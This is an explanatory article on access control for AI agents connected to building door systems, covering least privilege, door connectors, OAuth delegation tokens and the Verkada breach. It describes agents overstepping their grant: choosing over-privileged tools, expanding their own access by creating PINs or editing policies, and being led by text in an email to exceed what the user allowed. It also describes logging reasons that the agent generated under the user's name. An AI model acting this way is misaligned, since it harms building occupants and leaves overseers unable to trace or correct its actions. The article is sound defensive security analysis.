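# Access control for AI agents: how an assistant could misuse a person's credentials to open doors, and how to prevent it

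## What access control is, and why an AI agent strains it

Access control means deciding who may enter a place or use a resource, and enforcing that decision. A cupboard may need only a lock and key. An office building usually uses a door system, known in the trade as a physical access control system, which consists of card readers, controllers, electric locks and server software. In computing, access control covers the rules on who may read a file or run a program.

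An AI agent is a language model connected by software to tools, so it can act as well as answer. Given a situation, the model proposes an action, receives the result and proposes the next action. If one of its tools can reach the server that controls a building's locks, the agent can open doors. It does this on someone's behalf, using rights that come from that person or someone else, and those rights may be far broader than the task requires.

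Suppose Maya, a facilities coordinator, asks an assistant to let a contractor, Jonas, onto the third floor on Thursday from 10:00 to 12:00. Her building has four controlled doors: lobby, loading dock, third floor and server room. A receptionist lets visitors through the lobby, so Jonas needs access to only the third-floor door. Maya's badge opens the lobby, loading dock and third-floor doors. Her administrator account in the door software can unlock all four doors, issue badges and edit the rules on who may go where.

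When Maya holds her badge to a reader, the door system first identifies the badge. This is authentication, which means finding out who or what is making a request. The system then checks whether the badge may open this door at this hour, which is authorisation. At the server room, the system recognises Maya's badge but keeps the door shut because the badge isn't authorised to open it. Her badge's clearance, meaning all the places and operations the system allows it, covers three doors.

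US federal buildings treat authentication and authorisation as separate steps. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guidelines for the Use of PIV Credentials in Facility Access* (2018) describes a system that validates an employee's identity card, takes an identifier from it, and only then looks for that identifier on a list of people who may enter. The separation matters for agents because an assistant that holds Maya's credentials (her badge, her password, or a digital token that stands in for them) will pass authentication, so authorisation has to stop it from opening doors it shouldn't.

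### The access matrix

Computer scientists usually record who may do what in an access matrix, a table that Lampson proposed in *Protection* (1971) and thought general enough to cover nearly every scheme then in use. Each row is a domain, meaning a context that carries certain powers, and each column is an object that needs protecting. Each cell lists what that domain may do to that object. Here is the matrix for Maya's building, with the last two rows filled in according to her request.

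| | Lobby | Loading dock | Third floor | Server room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's badge | enter | enter | enter | nothing |
| Maya's administrator account | unlock, edit rules | unlock, edit rules | unlock, edit rules | unlock, edit rules |
| Jonas | nothing | nothing | enter, Thursday 10:00–12:00 | nothing |
| The assistant | nothing | nothing | admit Jonas, Thursday 10:00–12:00 | nothing |

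Maya's badge row suggests that she can't get into the server room, but one cell never settles the question. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) explains why, using a user called O'Hara and a file X. To find out whether O'Hara can get access to file X, you also have to check whether O'Hara can change the rules on the file, then whether O'Hara can change who may change them, and so on up. Maya's administrator account gives her two routes into the server room. She can unlock it directly, or she can add it to her own badge and walk in. The second route corresponds to the "owner" entry in Lampson's model, which lets a domain that owns an object write new rights to that object into any row. So Maya's clearance as a person includes the server room, whatever her badge row suggests. If she connects the assistant through her administrator account, the assistant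 acts from the second row of the table, not the fourth.

It's fine for Maya to have two rows. Saltzer and Schroeder suggest that anyone in charge of valuable information use a separate identity, without access to that information, for unrelated work, so that a mistake can't do much harm. Maya's badge serves a similar purpose. But the arrangement protects the server room only while the account isn't used for routine errands, such as letting in a contractor.

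A system with four doors could store the whole table. In a company with hundreds of doors and thousands of badges, most of the cells would be empty, so real systems store the table by column or by row. One method keeps each column with the resource it describes, as an access control list. The third-floor door, for example, has a list of the badges that may open it. The other method gives each row to its holder as a set of capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that each open one thing. Saltzer and Schroeder compare using the list to a shop clerk checking the names of credit customers, and the ticket to an ordinary door key.

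A system that checks a list of permitted users must identify who is asking, so someone can be held accountable, and access can be withdrawn by deleting an entry. A system that uses tickets accepts a ticket however the holder got it. This makes tickets quick to check and easy to hand on, but somebody has to stop people from copying them or passing them around, and it can be hard to tell afterwards who was responsible.

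An electronic badge usually works like a name on a list, with the holder's permissions stored in a panel or controller database. NIST recommends this because permissions written on the card itself would be hard to update or revoke. Many of the tokens that software agents carry work more like keys. NIST's 2026 post *Back to the Future* notes that any person or program that gets hold of a "bearer" token, a common kind, can present it. Most systems combine the two methods, checking a list first and then issuing temporary tokens for further access. The two have to be kept in sync, because removing someone from the list doesn't cancel a token they already hold.

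Two refinements save administrators from filling in cells one at a time. Under role-based access control, as NIST describes it, an administrator assigns privileges to each role and one or more roles to each person. Whoever takes over Maya's job title then gets access to the same doors. Under attribute-based access control, which Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) defined for US federal agencies, the system checks facts about the requester, the object, the operation and sometimes the circumstances against a policy. One rule can then admit any contractor with a booked visit during the booked hours.

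### Least privilege and complete mediation

The matrix records who may do what, but not which permissions to grant or when the system should check them. Saltzer and Schroeder proposed eight design principles for protection systems, and two of them matter most for agents.

Least privilege means giving every user and program only the rights they need to finish the job. Suppose Jonas drops his visitor's pass in the car park and a stranger picks it up on Friday. If the pass was set to open one door for two hours on Thursday, it no longer works, but if someone saved time by copying the facilities staff profile onto it, the stranger can open three doors. Saltzer and Schroeder valued the principle mainly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors. It also makes misuse quicker to investigate, since fewer programs hold the right that was misused.

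Organisations seldom follow the principle of least privilege, so agents are being added to systems that already grant far too many permissions. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite one vendor's analysis in which accounts on cloud services used just 1% of their permissions, and a separate count in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub had more permissions than they needed. The vendor's figure warrants some caution, but the second count also found excess permissions.

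Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. A loading-dock door wedged open violates this principle, because people can walk through unchecked. Reusing the result of an earlier check can violate it too. Suppose the third-floor controller saves time by storing the fact that it admitted Jonas at 10:00, and Maya cancels his visit at 10:30. Unless the cancellation also clears the stored result, Jonas can go out for coffee and come back in. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this shortcut. They also concluded from the principle that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. An assistant working under Maya's login undermines that requirement, because even a system that checks every request will attribute the assistant's requests to Maya.

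### What an agent changes

Most of the mistakes that NIST's post describes in current agent deployments are old ones: shared passwords, keys that stay valid for too long, and permissions that are too broad. The remedies it recommends mostly build on existing standards, which seems right for those mistakes. But the usual way of applying least privilege assumes that someone can list beforehand what a program will need to do, and nobody can fully do that for an agent. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, how an organisation should set least privilege for an agent when it can't fully predict the actions the agent will need.

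*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, November 2026), a survey of the field, attributes the problem to how agents run. In a conventional distributed system, programmers specify in code which components call which, and they keep that logic separate from data that outsiders supply. An agent instead builds its sequence of calls as it runs, from text that mixes instructions with outside material.

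Maya gives the assistant a goal and lets it choose the steps. The assistant could issue Jonas a pass that opens the third floor for two hours. It could add him to the facilities staff group, which would give him access to three doors with no end date. Or it could unlock the third-floor door from 10:00 to 12:00, which would let anyone else in too. All three options get Jonas in on time, so Maya can learn very little from his getting in about whether the assistant stayed within what she meant to allow.

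Zhou and Zhang conclude that least privilege has to begin with the choice of plan. They use the word grant for the part of a user's authority that an agent receives for a task, along with its conditions. (Having a tool is a different matter: the door software may offer the assistant an "unlock" command that Maya never meant it to use.) Write *g* for the goal and *q* for the standard the result must meet, and let Π_q(*g*) be all the plans that meet it. If *A*(π) is the set of permissions that plan π requires, and *G* is the set available under the current grant, the agent should look for

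π ∈ Π_q(*g*) such that *A*(π) ⊆ *G*.

The agent should look for a plan that is good enough and needs nothing beyond the grant. If several plans qualify, it should compare how much access and disclosure each involves, what each costs to run and how much the user has to do. If none qualifies, it should go back to Maya, who can widen the grant, accept a worse result or explain what she wants.

An administrator who waits for the assistant's plan and then trims its permissions to fit can still grant too much access, even though this resembles least privilege. If the plan is to add Jonas to the staff group, the assistant does need the right to edit groups. Trimming permissions to match the plan won't reveal that the plan itself needs more access than the task requires.

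Agents don't reliably choose the plan that needs the least authority unless they are prompted to. In a study of 544 scenarios cited by Parkinson and colleagues, 6 of 11 agents picked an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time when a less privileged one would have been enough. The tendency was common but not uniform across agents, and the study tested software tools rather than doors. Parkinson and colleagues explain it partly by the fact that the component choosing the steps rarely has any way to compare how much authority each option would take.

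Issuing narrower credentials sometimes works, but an assistant's next task may need different access. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant whose user connects it to GitHub with a broad, older type of token. The assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository the user can reach. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes only two read-only tools. A token limited to those would be safer, but the user's next task is to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may involve another repository. Maya's assistant has the same problem the day after Jonas's visit, when she asks it to replace a lost badge.

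What an agent reads during a task also strains access control. To book the visit, the assistant may open Jonas's email to find his surname and company. Suppose the email also mentions that he'll need the server room. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that helps an agent choose within a grant from a decision to enlarge the grant. Jonas's email can tell the assistant which Jonas to admit, but only someone with authority over the server room can extend the grant to include it, and Jonas has no such authority. A human assistant would probably see the difference and check with Maya. A language model receives both her request and his email as text, and nothing in the text itself shows which of them carries authority. Security researchers have long known a related weakness as the confused deputy, a program that uses its own legitimate authority for someone who was not entitled to it.

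Restricting the form of an outside message doesn't solve this. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow that asks a source whether a confidential draft may leave the organisation and accepts only "yes" or "no". A one-word answer leaves little room for hidden instructions, but it still decides whether the draft may leave, so the source must have the right to give it.

Finally, an agent can delegate parts of its task. It can pass the calendar check to one agent and the badge request to another, and those agents may delegate in turn. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes authority flowing along a chain of non-human principals, with each link a possible point of attack. A principal is any person, program or robot that holds rights or has requests made on its behalf. The door system then has to work out whether a request comes from Maya, from her assistant or from something her assistant started. *Overlaying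 Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) argues that every agent should therefore have its own identity and act only under a user's delegation, never by posing as the user.

Knowing which agent is acting does not by itself limit the total number of actions. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who wants to buy one item and whose agent delegates the purchase to two others, each allowed to buy one. Both agents stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items. Duplicate visitor passes can arise in the same way if two helpers each book one, or if a single helper gets no reply from the door software and tries again. Revoking an agent's credential also does not by itself cancel a request that the agent has already submitted. If Maya calls off the visit on Wednesday evening and revokes the assistant's access, a pass it booked on Tuesday can still become active at 10:00 on Thursday.

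## How an electronic door decides to open, and where software can step in

An AI assistant can open a door only by sending a request to software, which operates the same equipment that responds to Maya's badge. Following one badge through that equipment first is the simplest way to see where an assistant can act and how much it can do there.

### From the badge to the lock

Suppose Maya holds her badge up to the reader beside a door. The reader gives off a weak radio field that powers the chip in the badge, and the chip replies with an identifier. Older badges send the same number every time. Better ones also prove that they hold a secret key, so copying the number isn't enough to get in. The reader usually sends the identifier to a controller, a small computer that decides whether to unlock the door. The controller should be on the secure side of the wall, where someone outside can't tamper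 with it. A robot that carries its own badge goes through the same steps.

Some door readers require more than a badge. Ubiquiti's *Configuring Door Unlock Methods in UniFi Access* describes two such settings for the networking company's door system. One requires the user to present two credentials, such as a card and a PIN, within 10, 20 or 30 seconds. The other requires a second person, chosen by the administrator, to authenticate after the first.

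The controller then decides whether the identifier should open the door. Nexudus, whose software for shared workspaces connects to UniFi Access, describes the records involved: users are individual people; credentials are their cards, PINs and phone apps; and an access policy is a collection of doors. A policy can have a schedule, according to the developers' page *Access Policy*. So the system checks whose badge this is (Maya's), which policies she has (facilities staff), whether one of them includes the third floor, and whether its schedule covers 8:50.

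Write *u*(*b*) for the user who owns badge *b*, *P*(*u*) for that user's policies, and *D*(*p*) and *S*(*p*) for the doors and hours in policy *p*. In the simplest arrangement, badge *b* opens door *d* at time *t* if

there is some *p* ∈ *P*(*u*(*b*)) with *d* ∈ *D*(*p*) and *t* ∈ *S*(*p*).

One matching policy is enough to open a door, but real systems add exceptions. PerformanceHub's *Door & Gate Access* describes a management platform for gyms and similar sites in which a rule for one door overrides a rule for a group of doors, and a group's rule overrides the site's defaults. A member can also have personal permissions, and the door opens if either those or the general rules allow it. An administrator who reads only the site's defaults can therefore be wrong about who gets in.

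If the answer is yes, the controller operates a relay, a switch that turns the lock's current on or off. PerformanceHub lets an administrator set how long the door stays unlocked, from 1 to 30 seconds. A relay can also control things other than doors. Axis, which makes this kind of equipment, describes a lift where the relay module connects to one floor's button, and passengers have to enter the right PIN to reach that floor.

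The last step is the log entry. Home Assistant's *UniFi Access*, a guide to linking the door system to a home-automation program, describes an entry that shows whether each attempt was granted or denied. The entry also includes the person's name, the method (such as a card, a PIN or a face) and the raw result, when the door system supplies them.

### When the network or the power fails

Maya's badge will probably still work if the building loses its internet connection. The reader, controller, relay and lock are all on site, and many commercial systems have a controller that keeps its own copy of the rules, so it can look up a badge without contacting a server. A lock that has to check with a cloud service every time might not open during an outage, so a buyer should ask which kind it is.

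A controller that has lost its connection can't receive remote unlocks, new passes or cancellations. Suppose it has already stored Jonas's pass when it goes offline at 9:15, and Maya cancels the visit at 9:30. If the controller is still offline at 10:00, it will let him in. An assistant can truthfully report that it has cancelled the pass in the door software while the door still accepts it.

When the power fails, a "fail-secure" lock stays locked to people outside, and a "fail-safe" lock releases. The choice affects who can come in but shouldn't affect who can get out, because fire and building codes generally require that people can leave through an exit door without a key, a badge or special knowledge. In a fire, the person at the door may be a visitor with no badge or may be unable to see a keypad through the smoke, and the wiring may have burned through. If a crowd is pressing from behind,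 even a short wait for a server to unlock the door could kill people.

On many doors, the inside handle pulls back the latch mechanically, regardless of the electronics. A magnetic lock has no latch, so installers typically wire it to release when the fire alarm sounds, the power fails or someone uses an exit device. Safety codes differ between countries and make exceptions for places such as prisons.

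Free exit limits what any software should be able to do to a door. PerformanceHub, for example, has a "force-closed" setting that stops members from unlocking a door. On an exit door, the inside handle has to keep working whether a person or an assistant turned that setting on. Free exit also limits what access control can prevent and record. Anyone already on the third floor can open the door for Jonas from inside, and unless the door has an exit reader or a sensor, the log may have no record of it.

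### Five operations, ranked by power

An assistant usually reaches a door system through a connector, a program that offers a service's functions to an AI model as tools. Most of the connectors described here follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for doing this. Most of what these tools do to a door falls under five operations, which the table lists from least to most powerful.

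| Operation | What an assistant could do with it in Maya's building | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Read the log | Find out who opened the server room this week | No effect on the doors |
| Unlock one door once | Open the third floor to whoever is standing there | Seconds |
| Issue a visitor pass | Let Jonas onto the third floor on Thursday from 10:00 to 12:00 | Until the pass expires |
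| Create a badge or PIN | Give someone a new way to open every door that a chosen user can open | Until it expires or someone revokes it |
| Edit the rules | Add the server room to the facilities staff policy | Until someone changes it back |

The ranking is rough. One unlock of the server room could do more harm than a week's pass to the lobby.

Reading the log changes nothing, but it isn't harmless, because a report on which doors open outside business hours would help a burglar as well as a security manager. Some developers nevertheless stop at read-only access. pete-builds' *Access Tools* documents a community-made UniFi connector whose version 0.10 could only read, with unlocks, credentials and visitor passes postponed to a later release.

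A single unlock skips the badge lookup, so the door system checks whether the requester may unlock the door but not whether Jonas may enter. PerformanceHub's version works even on a door that an administrator has set to force-closed, because it is also the emergency override.

A visitor pass adds a new user whose access has an end date. The developers' guide *UniFi Access API* lists visitors with time-limited access by card, PIN, QR code or number plate. A pass is more powerful than a single unlock because it works repeatedly and with nobody watching, but it's still the better choice for Maya's request because it can be issued in Jonas's name. It's less powerful than a new badge, though only slightly if the door software lets a visitor pass have any door and any end date.

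Creating a badge or PIN changes *u*(*b*), the record of who owns which credential. *Credential*, another page for UniFi developers, explains that a PIN opens doors once someone assigns it to a user or visitor. The PIN then opens whichever doors that person is allowed to open. Suppose an administrator lets the assistant create PINs but not unlock doors. If the assistant can assign a new PIN to a user who is allowed to enter the server room, anyone who knows that PIN can enter too, and the log will probably record the entry under that user's name.

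Editing the rules changes *P*, *D* or *S*, so it can alter the result for every badge at once. An assistant allowed to edit the policy that governs it can add the server room to that policy. Saltzer and Schroeder described this problem in their example of O'Hara's file. Rule changes can also let people in without a badge. PerformanceHub's tools can unlock a door during chosen hours each week or keep it open until someone turns that setting off.

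An assistant that can create credentials or edit access rules can expand its own access, even if its original permissions looked narrow. An administrator who later revokes those permissions still has to find any credentials or rule changes the assistant made with them.

Rule editing also makes honest mistakes more likely. To update a site's rules through PerformanceHub, an assistant must fetch the whole rules document, change it and send it all back, because the new version replaces the old one. If Maya asks for a change to Friday's opening hours and the assistant leaves out a location restriction while copying, it may remove that restriction for the entire site.

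### What a remote unlock records

A log entry for Maya's badge at the third-floor reader at 8:50 is good evidence that the badge was there, but weaker evidence that Maya was, since she could have lent it to someone. The log also doesn't record a colleague who follows her through the door without swiping.

With a remote unlock, nobody has to present anything at the door. Ubiquiti lets people open doors remotely from a phone app if an administrator has enabled this. If Maya's assistant unlocks the third-floor door for Jonas this way, the log could record her account, the door and the time, but not Jonas's name. A visitor pass leaves a better record because Jonas has to use it at the reader.

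It may be unclear whether the door opened. PerformanceHub's unlock tool sends the command and returns without waiting for the device to confirm it, although the log can later mark the command as confirmed, failed or timed out. Tools from Hospitable, which makes software for managing short-term rentals, instead wait until the lock provider confirms the change (Laco, 2026, *Your AI can now access smart devices through Hospitable MCP*). One of the suggested requests is to unlock the front door because the cleaner is outside. The host will learn that the lock opened, but the lock cannot verify that the person outside is the cleaner.

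PerformanceHub requires a reason for every remote unlock and logs it under the acting user's name. But if the user hasn't given one, the tool's instructions call for the assistant to "generate a professional reason from the conversation context". An investigator could later find a sensible explanation under Maya's name that she never wrote or saw.

### Two connectors for office doors

The community-made UniFi Access server and Genea's connector can both change who gets through a building's doors. They differ mainly in whose permissions they use.

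PyPI's *UniFi Access MCP Server* lists 34 tools for version 0.4.2 of the first connector, covering all five operations in the table. A copy of the project's README on Claude Code Marketplaces' *UniFi Access MCP* lists 37, presumably for a different release. The connector can read some information with just an API key, a long password for programs. It needs a local administrator's username and password to lock and unlock doors, manage credentials and policies, issue visitor passes or even read events. Whoever installs the connector saves that login in its settings.

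By default, the connector hides PINs and the secret values of other credentials before passing data to the model. This keeps a colleague's PIN out of chat transcripts, but it doesn't reduce what the assistant can do to the doors, because the assistant can create a new PIN without seeing an old one.

Genea, which sells cloud-based access control, announced its connector in September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Genea brings AI agents to access control with role-based permissions*, the connector is off until an administrator turns it on for both the customer's account and the user's role. It then checks each request against the user's existing permissions in Genea. Like the UniFi connector, it asks for confirmation before certain changes.

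A receptionist might have an account that can only issue lobby passes. If the receptionist's AI assistant uses a UniFi connector with a full administrator's login, the door system will check the administrator's permissions instead of the receptionist's, and the assistant may be able to unlock the server room. The installer can restrict the login or switch off some kinds of change, but those limits are the same for everyone who uses that installation. Genea's connector should refuse the receptionist's request, though this is based on the company's announcement, not a test.

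For Maya, the difference is much smaller, because a check against her administrator account's permissions will rule out very little. Genea promises that the AI never has more control than its user, which is useful but doesn't limit the assistant to what Maya asked for. In Genea's example, a user asks to "give Jordan access to the third floor", and the connector finds the right location and access group. If the only group that includes the third floor also includes the loading dock, Jordan gets access to the loading dock as well.

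Other suppliers are adding connectors quickly. Genetec, which sells security software to large organisations, introduced one on December 1, 2026, with predefined skills and permissions that administrators control, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Genetec Introduces Security Center MCP Connector for AI-Assisted Security Workflows* (2026).

### One credential and many customers

A stored administrator login can be dangerous even without AI. In March 2021, attackers broke into Verkada, a Californian company that supplies cameras and access control to thousands of organisations. Verkada (2021) traced the breach to a server that its support team used for bulk maintenance, such as adjusting the image settings on customers' cameras. The attackers obtained credentials there that let them bypass the company's authorisation system, including its two-factor login. One of the hackers, Tillie Kottmann,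 told the Associated Press that the group had used valid credentials it found online to get into a "super" administrator account (Fortune, 2021).

The attackers viewed video or images from 97 customers, according to Verkada's *Summary* of the incident. For eight of those customers, they also got into access-control data, including badge credentials. Verkada had about 6,000 customers at the time, according to its *Security Update* (2021), so the attackers reached under 2% of them. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, said the attackers may have accessed 4,530 cameras.

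One route in was enough to reach 97 organisations, although getting hold of badge data isn't the same as opening a door. The credentials on the server could do far more than its routine jobs needed. A connector that holds an administrator's password creates a similar target, and some connectors are now designed to cover many customers. SecurityInfoWatch's *Brivo Introduces MCP Server for Security System Integrators* (2026) reports that Brivo, another access-control company, released one in October 2026 that lets security installers use an assistant to analyse their customers' accounts and monitor equipment. Those are reading tasks, at the bottom of the ranking, but they still give one assistant access to information about many buildings.

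### Homes and rentals

At home, the same person often owns the door, runs the software and talks to the assistant, so there may be no administrator to set limits. Google set one itself for its Home connector, which began rolling out to some US subscribers in September 2026. *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the connector lets outside agents control devices and read the home's history, but keeps door locks off limits. Digital Trends' *Your Google Home can now take orders from Claude* describes the limit as a block on unlocking connected doors. This prevents a confused or misled agent from using the connector to let in a burglar, though it also means the owner can't ask an agent to let in a plumber. The device history that agents can read may still reveal when the house is empty.

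Home Assistant leaves more to the owner. According to Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol*, the main connection requires an administrator account and by default offers every set of tools, including one that can read everything in the system and perform any action. An owner can choose a narrower set, which reaches only the devices the household has opened to voice assistants, or turn on a read-only option, which is off by default.

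In openHAB, another home-automation program, an assistant can do whatever the user who created its token can do, so the developers suggest creating a separate user with limited permissions. Full access to the programming interface is off by default, but the ordinary tools still let an assistant write automation rules that keep running after the conversation ends. If the assistant can command the front-door lock, it could write a rule that unlocks the door every weekday at five. A request for such a rule belongs with rule editing in the ranking, even though it may sound like a minor convenience.

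Hospitable's rental connector seems to offer less. When Laco announced the lock tools in May 2026, they could check, lock and unlock a lock, but couldn't add door codes. In September, a host asked on the same page about having an AI change guests' check-in and check-out times on the locks. Another user replied that this was already possible, because changing a reservation's times in the app or through an assistant automatically updates the lock's schedule. The host answered that the schedule sometimes doesn't update.

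When it does work, an assistant doesn't need a lock tool to change when a guest's code opens the door. Offices and gyms have similar links. PerformanceHub can copy people from membership systems every night and open doors according to their membership status, and Nexudus automatically gives team members the access that comes with a shared pass. An assistant that can edit bookings or memberships may therefore keep a good deal of control over the door even after its "unlock" tool is removed.

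## Three ways an assistant can hold a person's access

Maya's assistant needs a credential that the door software accepts before it can book Jonas's pass. Maya could lend it her own login, the building's login service could issue it a token for this task, or an administrator could give it its own account. Jonas gets the same pass in all three cases, but they differ in whose name is on the request and how much damage someone could do by stealing the credential.

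| Arrangement | What the assistant holds | Who the request appears to come from | Name in the log | What a thief gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed login | Maya's password or logged-in session | Maya | Maya | All four doors, badges and rules, until Maya changes her password and ends open sessions |
| Task token | A short-lived token naming Maya and the assistant | The assistant, acting for Maya | Both, if the door software keeps both | The operations the token allows, until it expires |
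| Own identity | A key or password that belongs to the assistant | The assistant | The assistant, and Maya only if the request includes her name | Everything the assistant may do for anyone, until an administrator revokes the key |

### Borrowing Maya's login

An assistant that uses Maya's login is impersonating her, and the door software has no sign that anyone else is involved. Maya can type her password into the assistant's settings or let the assistant control a browser where she is already logged in. Much of the appeal of this approach is that it needs no cooperation from the company that makes the software.

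An assistant that works in Maya's browser may never learn her password. After she logs in, the door software gives her browser a session cookie, a token that the browser sends with every request so she doesn't have to log in again. Whoever controls the browser has her access, even if she had to pass a two-factor check to log in.

Checking requests against Maya's administrator account blocks very few of them. If a server-room pass turns up under Maya's name, neither she nor her employer can use the log to show whether she or the assistant made it. The software has no separate entry for the assistant, so to cut it off, Maya has to change her own password and end her own sessions.

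Some products at least keep the password away from the model. Meta's personal assistant Muse, which launched in September 2026, gives each user a virtual machine, a computer that runs as software on someone else's hardware. According to Meta's account of the design, described in Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026), a background service in the virtual machine stores the user's credentials, and the model works only with stand-ins for them. Another component swaps in the real credential as each request leaves the machine.

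If the design works as Meta describes, nobody can trick the model into revealing a password, because it never had one. Search Engine Journal found no independent check of this. Either way, the assistant can do whatever the logged-in user can do, and Meta wrote that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity". A door system connected this way would keep Maya's password safe but log every unlock by the assistant as hers.

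The UniFi connector described earlier, which saves an administrator's login in its settings, can use either a borrowed login or an identity of its own. If the installer saves Maya's login, the assistant impersonates Maya for everyone who uses the connector, including the receptionist. If the installer creates an account just for the connector, the log will at least record that a request came through the connector.

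### A token for the task

OAuth 2.0, a web standard from 2012, lets a person give one service limited access to another without handing over a password. If the door software supports it, Maya could connect her assistant like this:

1. The assistant sends Maya's browser to the building's login service, along with its own name and the permission it wants, such as "create visitor passes".
2. Maya logs in there. The assistant doesn't receive her password.
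3. The login service shows her what the assistant has asked for, and she accepts or refuses.
4. If she accepts, the service sends her browser back to the assistant with a one-time code.
5. The assistant trades the code for an access token. In the newer versions of this flow, it must also present a secret it invented in step 1, so that someone who intercepts the code can't use it.
6. The assistant sends the access token with each request to the door software, which checks that the token is genuine, hasn't expired and covers the operation.

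The login service may also issue a refresh token, which the assistant can exchange for new access tokens without asking Maya again. Anyone who steals the refresh token, along with whatever else the login service asks for, can keep getting new access tokens long after the original one has expired. Maya also approved only a kind of operation in step 3, on a screen that probably didn't mention Jonas, the third floor or Thursday.

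OAuth doesn't specify what an access token must contain, so the token might name only Maya. A later standard, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693, 2020), lets the token name the assistant too. The assistant sends the login service a subject token, which identifies the person whose authority it wants to use, and an actor token, which identifies the assistant itself. It can also name the service it wants to reach and the operations it needs. The login service then decides whether the assistant may act for Maya. To help with that decision, Maya's own token can include an optional entry, defined by the standard, that lists who may act for her.

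If the answer is yes, the login service issues a new token, which might contain this:

```json
{
  "iss": "building-login",
  "aud": "door-software",
  "sub": "maya",
  "act": { "sub": "visitor-assistant" },
  "scope": "visitor-pass:create",
  "exp": 1796721000
}
```

`iss` identifies the issuer, and `aud`, for audience, identifies the only service that should accept the token. Maya is the subject (`sub`) and the assistant is the actor (`act`). The scope allows the assistant to create visitor passes, and the long number is the expiry time, 09:10 UTC on Tuesday, December 8, 2026. The login service signs the whole token, so if the assistant changes "visitor-pass:create" to a broader scope, the signature no longer matches and the door software should reject the token.

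The token expires two days before Jonas arrives, but the assistant needs it only while booking the pass, which has its own valid hours. A thief who steals the token on Tuesday afternoon can't use it, but one who steals it at 09:05 has five minutes to create passes, and those passes could stay valid much longer unless something else limits them.

Deleting the `act` line turns this into an impersonation token. RFC 8693 allows both kinds and distinguishes them much as the table above does. With impersonation, nobody can tell the actor from the subject, while with delegation the actor keeps a separate identity. So a supplier who promises that its connector "uses OAuth tokens" hasn't told the buyer whether those tokens will show the door software that an assistant is involved.

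The `act` entry can also contain another `act` entry. If Maya's assistant passes the booking to a helper, the new token can name the helper as the current actor, with the assistant listed inside as the previous one. Under the standard, services should base access decisions only on the subject and the current actor, and earlier actors are listed for information. An investigator can read the chain, but it doesn't mean that anyone checked each handover.

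### An identity for the assistant

An administrator can also register the assistant as a separate principal, with its own credential and its own row in the access matrix. A private key is a safer credential than a password because the assistant can prove that it holds the key without sending it to anyone. If the assistant's row allows only third-floor visitor passes, it can't open the server room, even if Maya, who can open it herself, asks it to.

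This suits jobs that no one requests at the time, such as deleting expired passes every night. It suits Maya's errand less well if the door software checks only the assistant's row. The assistant would then be a confused deputy, because the receptionist, who can issue only lobby passes, could ask it for a third-floor pass and get one, as with the shared UniFi login.

To prevent this, the door software has to consider the person as well as the assistant. Write *C*(*u*) for the clearance of the person asking, *C*(*a*) for the assistant's clearance and *G*, as before, for the permissions in the current grant. An operation *x* should go ahead only if

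*x* ∈ *C*(*u*) ∩ *C*(*a*) ∩ *G*.

The receptionist's request fails because a third-floor pass is outside *C*(*u*), and Maya's request for the server room fails because it's outside *C*(*a*). If the assistant tries to book a third-floor pass for someone other than Jonas, both clearances may allow it, in which case only *G* blocks it.

The assistant's own identity works best combined with a task token that names both Maya and the assistant, so that the door software can identify whose clearances to compare. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and argue that, besides identifying the agent, a system should let a person trace every consequential action to a human, check that it stayed within what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably allow all three.

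South and colleagues proposed a way to combine the two in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). Their design extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, a companion standard that lets one service confirm who has logged in at another. It links three tokens. The first identifies Maya. The second identifies the assistant and can include details such as its abilities and known limits. The third, a delegation token, refers to the other two and lists what the assistant may do for her and for how long. They also want software to turn a person's plain-language wishes into access rules that somebody can inspect.

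The door software could then check an unfamiliar assistant, and the building's owner would know whose assistant it was. That seems a real improvement on an anonymous browser session, but a signature proves only who made a statement about the assistant, not that the statement is true or current. The assistant's maker could describe it accurately in January and replace the underlying model in February. The scheme also works only if assistants use it, and an assistant with a borrowed login can leave out the extra tokens.

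### What MCP requires and what NIST is planning

MCP, the standard behind most of the connectors described earlier, uses OAuth as its main way of authorising agents, as Booth and colleagues note. The November 2025 version of the specification makes authorisation optional. When a connector that an assistant reaches over the web does use it, the assistant must say which connector it wants a token for and must use the invented secret from step 5. The connector must reject any token that the login service issued for something else, so a genuine token for Maya's calendar shouldn't work on the door connector.

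The connector also mustn't pass the assistant's token on to the service behind it, and needs a separate credential for that service. This rule keeps the token from reaching services it wasn't issued for, but the second credential can bring back the problems of a shared login. Suppose the assistant presents a token that names both Maya and itself, and the connector checks it carefully, then logs in to the door server with an administrator's password. The door server's log will name only the administrator, so unless the connector keeps its own record, the action can't be traced to Maya or the assistant.

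A token exchange could carry both names across that gap, if the door server accepts such tokens. MCP doesn't require this, and its November 2025 version doesn't require a token to name an actor. Its OAuth rules also aren't meant for connectors that run as local programs on the user's computer and communicate with the assistant directly. Those connectors are supposed to get their credentials from their local environment, such as a settings file. So a buyer can't infer much from "MCP-compatible" about which of the three arrangements a product uses.

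NIST is trying to work out how existing standards should fit together. Its February 2026 concept paper, by Booth and colleagues, proposes a project that would build example systems from commercial products and publish a practical guide. The candidate standards include OAuth and OpenID Connect for delegation and login, SPIFFE for giving running programs cryptographic identities, and SCIM for creating and removing accounts across many systems. Another is Next Generation Access Control, an attribute-based standard with built-in support for delegation.

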